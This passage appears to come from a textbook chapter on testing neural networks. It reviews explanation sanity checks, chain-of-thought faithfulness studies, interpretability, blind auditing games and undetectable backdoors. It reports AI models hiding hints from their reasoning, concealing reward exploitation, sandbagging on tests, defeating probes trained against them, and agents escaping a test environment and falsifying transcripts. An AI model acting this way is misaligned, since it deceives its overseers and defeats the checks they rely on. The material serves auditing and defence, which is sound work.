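Repairing a network can also lower its test score. In the same study, a classifier of everyday photographs had learned to recognise horses from a source tag in the corner. Correcting this reduced its test accuracy from 78% to 73%. Some of this loss may be harmless, because the tag still helped on the ordinary test images, but developers would need to test it on images without the tag to find out.

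### Checking that a heat map depends on the network

A heat map that highlights the lungs can reassure testers even when the network used something else to make its prediction. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) warn in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that plausible explanations encourage confirmation bias unless people also see contrasting cases. Testers therefore need to check an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes what the network did.

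*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two simple checks for heat maps. One replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that reflects that learning should change. The other compares the network with one trained on shuffled labels. The second network can memorise its training examples but does no better than chance on new ones. If both networks produce similar heat maps, the maps can't be describing how the images relate to their correct labels.

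Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions using a late layer, passed the checks. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works backwards through the network, failed them. Its heat maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no training.

Some results depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After randomisation, its maps still showed the outline of a bird, but so many scores had switched between positive and negative that the signed maps no longer correlated with the originals. A person looking only at the outline could have mistaken a map from a randomised network for a genuine explanation.

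In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues disputed how much these checks prove. They showed that random noise gets an excellent score because two unrelated noise images are very different, which gives noisy explanation methods an advantage. They also pointed out that randomising the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the early layers filter out a patch of grass, no later layer can respond to it, so a faithful heat map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation.

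Binder and colleagues compared the checks with an occlusion test, which hides parts of an image in order of their supposed importance and measures how much the network's output changes. Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients in this test, reversing the earlier ranking. But an image with hidden parts is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the image is strange rather than because the hidden parts mattered. The researchers used blurred patches to reduce this problem.

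The result of a randomisation check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed a randomisation check on these images. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing the checks as a necessary condition for any explanation method, but the replies support a more limited use. A tester can run the checks on the network being tested and investigate any map that hardly changes, but shouldn't use the scores to rank methods.

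### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

In well-known demonstrations of explanation tools, the researchers often knew which shortcut to look for, which a tester usually doesn't. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, deliberately trained a classifier on pictures in which the wolves had snow behind them, then used LIME to show that it recognised wolves by the snow.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as defective if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the class trained with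 the shortcut. Normal networks moved fewer than 10%.

Heat maps could reveal the tag when researchers knew about it and examined images that contained it. On a scale where 1 means identical, the maps for the hand X-rays had an average similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 with a map highlighting only the tag. But maps of normal networks, which did not rely on the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a tester could easily have reported a fault that wasn't there. When the images contained no tag, the maps gave no clear sign that a network was defective, and none of the methods reliably detected reliance on the blurred background.

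The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. For defective networks, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions. It was 3 among those who saw any of three kinds of explanation but did not know about possible shortcuts, so explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned about the shortcuts and used TCAV, a tool that measures how much a network's output depends on a concept the user chooses.

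A reply the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argued that Adebayo and colleagues' measures were hard to interpret and could not fairly compare different kinds of explanation. It proposed measuring how well explanations distinguish defective networks from normal ones. By this measure, explanations often contained substantial information about unknown shortcuts, but people could not easily see it. Software might therefore be able to use explanations that human reviewers can't. It would have to learn from examples of defective networks and still work on shortcuts unlike those in the examples.

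### Whether written reasoning explains an answer

Language models can explain their answers in words, and many write out a chain of reasoning before answering, but this text may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Camburu found that an earlier type of network, trained to explain its predictions, could produce contradictory explanations, such as that an image contained a dog and that the same image did not. Either the explanations did not describe how the network decided, or its way of deciding was flawed.

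In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably caused the change, and a faithful account would mention it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%, so a tester who relied on R1's reasoning to find the hints would have missed about six in ten.

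The researchers also trained models on tasks in which a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to use the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions without planted hints. They asked models to compare two things and then reversed the question, for example "Is X longer than Y?" and "Is Y longer than X?" Some models tended to answer "yes" to both, or "no" to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. This pattern appeared in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

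Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost perfectly in one study and poorly in the other. A model can give consistent answers without disclosing everything that influenced them, so neither figure is a general measure of how faithful its reasoning is. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so testers would need to repeat the measurements on newer ones.

Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to do the task. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models struggled to hide what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without writing out the steps. A tester can check whether a model relies on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not rely on the part that was removed or changed.

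### Whether explanations help people find faults

A faithful explanation may still not help the person reading it much. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) studied this at Oregon State University with 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent lose a simplified battle game and looked for faults in its reasoning. The explanation showed part of the agent's search: the moves it evaluated, the positions it predicted would follow, and its estimated chance of winning from each.

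The researchers used ten faults that had occurred naturally and exaggerated some to make them easier to notice. In one, the agent predicted that it would face two soldiers of a certain type in the next round, although its opponent had only one building that could produce them, and it could produce only one per round.

Everyone saw the same explanations, but 33 randomly chosen participants also followed a procedure adapted from the US Army's after-action reviews. For each decision, they wrote what the agent had done, why they thought it had done so, and what they would change. They answered similar questions about each problem they found, and finished one part of the explanation before starting the next.

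| | With procedure | Without procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real faults | 18% | 12% |

The procedure nearly tripled the share of faults found. According to the paper's summary, participants using it were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but this figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. Even with the procedure, people missed about three-quarters of the faults, and most of their reports were mistaken. The study doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody worked without them. It also can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of working in a fixed order.

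Rachum and colleagues review studies that did compare explanations. In one, researchers hid the position of the player's ship from an agent playing Space Invaders. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% when they saw altered game scenes that would have led the agent to act differently. In a small study, *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people found more faults when they could search for particular kinds of behaviour than when they watched a fixed selection of clips. Being able to test an idea seems to help, which fits the Oregon State study, where writing down a reason helped.

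Results are less encouraging when a language model uses the explanations. Rachum and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no explanation method improved a language model's predictions of another model's behaviour. In another, tools that performed well on their own often failed to help an AI agent investigate a model.

They propose judging explanations by how well they help an AI coding agent repair a broken system. The agent would receive the system and an explanation tool, try to fix the system, and be scored on how well the repaired version performed. A comparison agent would have the same source code and weights but no explanation tool. They have not yet published results, but the comparison would test whether the explanation helped more than ordinary debugging would have, a question many studies leave open.

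### When an explanation counts as test evidence

Suppose a heat map suggests that a scan reader relies on the metal marker beside the patient. Before recording this as a test result, a tester could take the following steps:

1. Turn the heat map into a prediction that could fail, such as "removing the marker will lower the probability of pneumonia by at least 0.2 in most scans".
2. Check the explanation tool on networks with known behaviour, including one trained to rely on a marker, one that ignores markers and one with random weights.
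3. Test the prediction on new scans by removing only the marker. For comparison, cover a patch of the same size elsewhere.
4. If the prediction holds, record the measured change as evidence of the fault, and the heat map as the reason for looking.
5. After the repair, repeat the test without using the heat map as the measure of success, and rerun all earlier tests on the new version.

A clean heat map is evidence that a network has no shortcut only if reviewers would probably have noticed one. To test this, the hospital could plant markers in the training data of 20 trial networks, mix these with normal networks, and ask reviewers who don't know about the markers to find the defective ones. If they find 18 of the 20 and raise few false alarms, a clean review is useful evidence that a network doesn't rely on visible markers. It would be only weak evidence about a shortcut such as a blurred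 background, unless a separate trial showed that reviewers could detect that too.

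## What inspecting the network's internals adds to testing

The two vault alarms pass the same four ordinary tests but disagree when both keys are turned only halfway. A tester who knew that one alarm compares the keys and the other counts them would think of trying half-turned keys.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal computations and check their explanations by intervening on those computations. This work could help testers find inputs on which the network is likely to fail. It could also uncover information that a language model used but left out of its written reasoning.

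### Recording activations and changing them

Testers begin by recording activations, the intermediate values that a network computes for a particular input. In the vault alarms, these are the values of the hidden units h₁ and h₂. In activation patching, testers copy an activation from one run into another to see whether the output changes.

Suppose a tester runs each alarm with only key A turned and saves the activations. The tester then runs it again with both keys turned, but replaces one hidden unit's activation with its saved value.

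| Run with both keys turned | First network's y | Second network's y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 0.16 (silent) | 0 (silent) |
| h₁ replaced | 1.12 (alarm) | −1 (silent) |
| h₂ replaced | 0.05 (silent) | 2 (alarm) |

In the first network, h₁ distinguishes one turned key from two. In the second, h₂ keeps the alarm silent when both keys have turned. Its formula is max(0, a + b − 1), so it stays at zero until a and b add up to more than 1. Two half-turned keys add up to exactly 1, so the tester can predict that the second alarm will sound. The tester still has to run that test and decide what the right answer is.

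Patching can give misleading results. The patched runs in the table combine values that neither network could produce by itself, and a large network may react to such a combination in ways that never occur in use. A large network may also have several parts that do the same job, so disabling one may change nothing even though the network normally relies on it.

### Information that is present and information that is used

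A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. A linear probe calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the list of activations, w and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and p is the estimated probability that the fact is true. As Barez and colleagues recount, work of this kind flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information in language networks, such as sentence length and syntactic categories.

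A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network that reads lung scans has one hidden unit, h₁, that measures cloudiness in the lungs and another, h₂, that equals 1 if the image contains a metal marker and 0 otherwise. If the output is y = 0.9h₁, a probe can detect the marker perfectly from h₂, although the marker has no effect on the diagnosis. The probe would do equally well if the output were y = 0.5h₁ + 0.4h₂, which uses the marker as a shortcut. Setting h₂ to zero on an image with a marker distinguishes the two networks, because it lowers the score by 0.4 in the second and leaves it unchanged in the first.

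A flexible probe may also learn the task on its own from raw details in the activations. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If the probe gets 92% right on the real labels and 88% on the random ones, most of its success comes from its ability to memorise.

### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Activations are harder to read when a single neuron responds to several distinct concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes them as widespread in language models. The leading explanation, superposition, is that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. This works as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

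Suppose a customer service chatbot represents three concepts with two neurons:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refund request | 1 | 0 |
| Message in Spanish | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Angry customer | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds to refunds and Spanish, and neuron 2 responds to Spanish and anger. Neither neuron represents a single concept, but each concept activates a different combination of the two.

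A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such patterns without knowing the concepts beforehand. It turns the activations x into a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the features:

f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)
x̂ = W_d f + b_d
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Wₑ, bₑ, W_d and b_d are the autoencoder's own weights. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations x̂. The second part penalises active features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Researchers also fix the length of each feature's pattern, since otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the features' values.

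If a message produces activations of 3 and 4, the Spanish feature at strength 5 rebuilds them exactly, because 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. A refund feature at strength 3 and an anger feature at strength 4 together also rebuild them exactly. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for the first explanation and 0.7 for the second, so training favours the Spanish feature. But an angry refund request in English could produce the same two activations, and the autoencoder would identify the wrong concept. Large networks have many more neurons, which makes such an exact overlap less likely, but the method still relies on the assumption that the network uses few features at a time.

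Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of weights. They also discuss known defects, including duplicate features, features that never activate, and features that change when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same layer of an 8-billion-weight model shared only about 30% of their features. An auditor who finds no worrying features with one autoencoder might find some with another.

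Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also do well on common measures of quality. A tester therefore needs to compare results with those from a random network, as the sanity checks for heat maps do.

### Tracing a circuit

A circuit is a group of connected components that carries out part of a network's computation. One well-known circuit in language models continues repeated phrases. If a text mentions "Littlewood and Strigini" and later "Littlewood and", the circuit raises the probability of "Strigini". One component labels each word with the word before it. A later component finds an earlier position labelled with the current word and copies the word at that position.

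To trace a circuit, researchers first compare activations on inputs that do and don't produce the behaviour. They then use gradients or patching to estimate which components affect which others. To test the proposed circuit, they disable it, which should remove the behaviour. They also keep the circuit intact and replace all other activations with their averages, which should preserve the behaviour.

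Suppose a network does a task correctly 90% of the time. Removing one circuit, a subset of the network's components, lowers accuracy to 12%, while keeping only that circuit gives 80%. The circuit is clearly important, but it does not account for the last 10 percentage points. Rare failures may come from components outside the circuit, so a tester looking for them can't ignore those components.

### Whether neurons are already readable

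In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, disputed the need for sparse autoencoders. He had helped find some of the best-known evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. One famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now believes it detected a V shape common to both.

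He argues that many of a neuron's apparently unrelated meanings develop from one another during training. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimated that about 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He acknowledges that the new figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it.

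In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sends each fragment of text to a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire strongly on a passage, and was 95% accurate when the alternatives were random text.

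A description that predicts when a neuron fires with 95% accuracy can still be unreliable for finding rare behaviour. Suppose the neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the predictions are wrong 5% of the time whether or not it fires. Among a million passages, the description would correctly select 950 and wrongly select 49,950, so fewer than 2% of the selected passages would activate the neuron.

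inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the sparsity result on 23 open models. The researchers measured how many neurons each model needs to keep its error within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 for each fragment of text in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. If nobody understood 3% of those 286,000, about 8,600 unexplained neurons would contribute to every fragment.

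Critics also object to the broader conclusion. The Stanford researcher Chris Potts called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters calls the work well thought through but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories can check whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished architectures.

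The Goodfire results are good evidence that individual neurons are easier to describe than most researchers believed. This could let testers study a network without first training an autoencoder. But describing every neuron would still not explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer, or show that the answer is right.

### Blind audits of models with planted faults

The best evidence about whether tools for inspecting a network's internals help testers comes from auditing games. One team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another team looks for it without knowing what it is.

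In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise with a language model they had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered its objective, some with the help of sparse autoencoders. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it. The exercise shows that greater access can help, but not how much of the benefit came from the internals rather than the data.

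In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

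| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only inputs and outputs. Steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations, made the results worse because the steered models often generated admissions of faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

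The usefulness of internal tools depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and how strongly they had trained the models not to confess it. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from example conversations. With the stronger training against confession, internal tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

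In a few cases an internal tool made a large difference. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's scepticism about AI regulation in one run out of 16. A sparse autoencoder raised this to eight by showing the agent features related to AI policy. But when the agent investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, it saw a feature for the format of programming problems and still asked only general questions about coding. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger agents may make better use of the tools.

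These rates give a rough idea of how much confidence a clean audit adds. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and never raises a false alarm. At the rates for the document-trained models that were easiest to audit, a clean result with chat alone would reduce that chance to 6.2%, and adding an average internal tool would reduce it to 5.6%. The best tool for these models, the varied texts, succeeded in 86.6% of runs, so a clean result with it would reduce the chance to 1.5%.

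Later benchmarks help explain when inspecting internals is worth the effort. *Pando* (2026) varied whether a model explained its decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal method. When they were missing or misleading, gradient-based methods helped. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer clinical questions. All three internal tools it tested helped auditors find racial biases, but steering made age biases harder to find.

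Internal tools have had better results on smaller models. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers built a catalogue of features shared by several models, then looked for features in a new model that the catalogue did not explain. They planted hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, and the method ranked the planted objective first in all six runs on models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They compared the method with sparse autoencoders and a related method on one model family, where both alternatives failed.

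Planted faults may be unusually easy to detect by inspecting a network's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that brief, narrow training changes a small and readable part of the network, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

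AuditBench also can't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute that included harmless models. The auditors had to find models that deliberately underperformed on tests. In the first phase they judged only one model out of five correctly, missing one that underperformed and accusing all three harmless ones. Probes gave better evidence than transcripts, but harmless habits such as using double negatives also set them off, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust the results.

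### Internal evidence in release decisions and investigations

Developers have begun to inspect a model's internals before releasing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

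The tool helped to diagnose several safety-related behaviours. It also revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked these cases with other methods, which is essential because the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions. The assessment shows that inspecting internals can reveal problems that a transcript leaves out, but a handful of case studies isn't enough to estimate what share of such problems the tool would find.

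Developers may need this kind of evidence more as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models that explain less resemble the cases in *Pando* where internal tools helped.

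Lindsey also describes growing demand for investigations after an AI system has done something wrong, and his team at Anthropic has worked on several. Investigators elsewhere have had to work without access to internals. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their controlled environment and broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The evaluator METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it assessed. METR could not run the main model involved, and neither its report nor OpenAI's mentions activations. Records of the model's internals might have helped, but the tools for studying long tasks by AI agents are still immature.

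### Proofs built from explanations

An explanation of a network can also support a mathematical guarantee. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) tried this on small networks that pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers that can each take 64 values, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. A computer can run the network on all of them, which proves its exact accuracy. Checking every input is infeasible for a chatbot, since a message of 100 text fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possibilities.

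A compact proof uses an explanation to avoid checking every input. In the method *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes, researchers write a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a worst-case bound on the network's accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is weaker or the calculation takes longer, but the bound still holds.

Suppose an explanation shows that, apart from one term it doesn't cover, the network always scores the largest number at least 5 points above the others. If the program calculates from the weights that this term can change the gap by at most 2 points, the network must be right on all 17 million inputs.

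Now suppose there are ten unexplained terms, and each can change the gap by 0.8 in either direction. Together they could change it by 8, so the proof fails. If their directions were random, they would reverse the answer only about 1% of the time, but we can't assume randomness in a worst-case proof. Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors" and identify it as a key obstacle.

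"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and explanations that described the network more faithfully gave tighter bounds on its accuracy. A proof can therefore be used to measure how good an explanation is, which is difficult to judge by reading the explanation.

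The method has not scaled far. The networks had one layer and lacked components found in ordinary language models, and the researchers could not shorten one major part of the proof. A follow-up by Wu and colleagues later in 2024 again used small networks trained on a mathematical task. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour, which would be easier to extend but would not be guarantees. A proof about a chatbot would also need a mathematical definition of a correct answer, which is usually missing.

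### How much to rely on internal evidence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for relying more on models' internals in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared the goal to a brain scan for AI and hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Inspecting internals appeals to testers because a model that detects a test can change its answers but may not be able to hide the computation behind them.

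Researchers at two leading laboratories have since put less emphasis on understanding networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends judging the work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that resemble the ones researchers ultimately care about. For example, a team might try to extract a secret that a model has learned to conceal, and compare a method that uses the model's internals with asking the model in different ways.

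The simpler method has sometimes done better in comparisons of this kind. Nanda's team reported in March 2025 that probes built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data, even though the autoencoder added work and complexity.

Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes that its main aim used to be a full understanding of how networks work, but that over the past year it has given more weight to research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. He argues mostly that this research is needed, because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative and developers have real misbehaviour to explain. This is a good reason to invest in tools for inspecting a model's internals, but weaker evidence that the existing ones are reliable enough to clear a model for release.

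Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the failures that behavioural tests miss. They also warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence. Suppose reviewers watch a feature labelled "deception" throughout a test and it never activates. This is reassuring only if the feature usually activates when the model deceives someone. The reviewers would have to measure that on known cases of deception, including kinds they did not use to find the feature.

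Developers can also make an internal monitor useless by training against it. If they adjust a model until a deception probe stops responding, the model may have become honest, or it may now represent deception in a way that the probe can't detect. One precaution is to keep a second probe, built from different data, out of training and use it only for the final check.

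## Establishing how the network was made

If a deception probe detects nothing during a test, that is little evidence that the model is honest if its developers trained it not to trigger the probe. An auditor usually can't tell from the weights whether they did, and needs records of the training. Records are also usually needed to establish other facts about the network's history, such as whose data it was trained on and who has changed it since.

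In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt distinguishes interpretability, which concerns a model's functioning and outputs, from transparency, which concerns how people design, test and govern it. He uses a third term, traceability, for the evidence someone must keep so that others can investigate the system later. Confidence in how a network was made depends on both transparency and traceability.

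### What a buyer needs to know

A hospital that is considering a network for reading chest scans could ask for the following information.

| What the hospital needs to know | How someone could check it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Where the training scans came from | Match a random sample to the source hospitals' records | Whether those patients resemble this hospital's |
| Whether the labels are right | Have other radiologists relabel a random sample | Mistakes that both groups make |
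| Which objective and code the developers used | Review the code and confirm that the training logs refer to the same version | Faults that the reviewers missed |
| Whether training took place as described | Repeat all or part of it | What the network learned |
| Which model the developers started from, and what they changed later | Follow signed records back from the delivered weights | Whether the starting model was sound |
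| Who could alter the data, code or weights | Inspect permissions and access logs | Misuse by people with legitimate access |

Data documentation covers the first two rows. According to Mittelstadt, an account of training data can include its source, how people collected it, its quality and gaps, and how developers cleaned and standardised it. Developers often put this information in a standard document, called a datasheet for a dataset or a model card for a model.

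A datasheet can reveal a problem before anyone trains a network. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, a breakdown of cases by source would have shown that a network could do well just by recognising the hospital.

The hospital also needs to check that the datasheet is accurate. Suppose radiologists relabel 300 randomly chosen scans and find no errors. By the same calculation as for a run of passed tests, they can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the labels are wrong. In a dataset of 100,000 scans, that still allows 1,000 wrong labels. Errors scattered at random may do little harm, but the same number chosen deliberately could do much more.

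### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature lets the hospital check that the weights it received are the ones the developer released. Software reduces the file of weights to a short number called a hash. Changing one weight from 0.76 to 0.77 gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody has a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The developer then combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key.

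Here is one common method, worked through with small numbers. The file's hash is 4, the secret key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The developer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The hospital calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the file's hash. If someone had altered the file so that its hash was 5, the check would have failed. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so outsiders can't feasibly work out the secret key from the public one.

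A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file, but not that the network is any good. A developer that unknowingly trained a network on mislabelled scans can still produce a valid signature for its weights, and so can a thief who has stolen the key.

Signatures can also protect a record of a model's lineage, meaning the models it came from and the changes made at each step. Developers rarely build a model from scratch. The scan reader's developer might take another company's base model, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset), and then round its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A signed record of each step can list the hashes of the old weights, the data, the code and the new weights, so that the hospital can trace the final model back to the base model.

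If anyone later changes a file or a record, the hashes no longer match. But the developer could have signed a false record, such as one that lists a dataset of 100,000 scans when the training also used 500 others. The hashes would still match the listed files, so the hospital would have to find out whether training on those files produces those weights.

### Backdoors that tests and inspection can miss

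The hospital can't skip all this and rely on thoroughly testing the network it receives, partly because the network might have a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. Ordinary test inputs are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so a network with a backdoor can pass every test.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are infeasible to detect. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network to approve or reject loans. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor, then sell applicants small changes to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantee approval. The bank would not find the backdoor by measuring the network's accuracy on ordinary applications.

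Their first result applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures. The backdoored network behaves differently from the clean one only when fine details of the input form a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can make. A tester who can send inputs to both networks can't feasibly find even one on which they differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones. The result assumes that signatures are secure, as does the hospital when it checks the signature on its scan reader. The result does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who inspects the weights.

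Their second result covers that case, but only for certain simple models, including a type of network with one hidden layer. The dishonest company uses the agreed data and training algorithm, but tampers with the random numbers that the algorithm starts from. An inspector who has the weights, the training data and even the random numbers still has no feasible way to tell the network from a clean one. This assumes that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. One of them is finding a group of points that are all connected to each other, hidden in a large random network of connections. Cryptographers and complexity theorists widely believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

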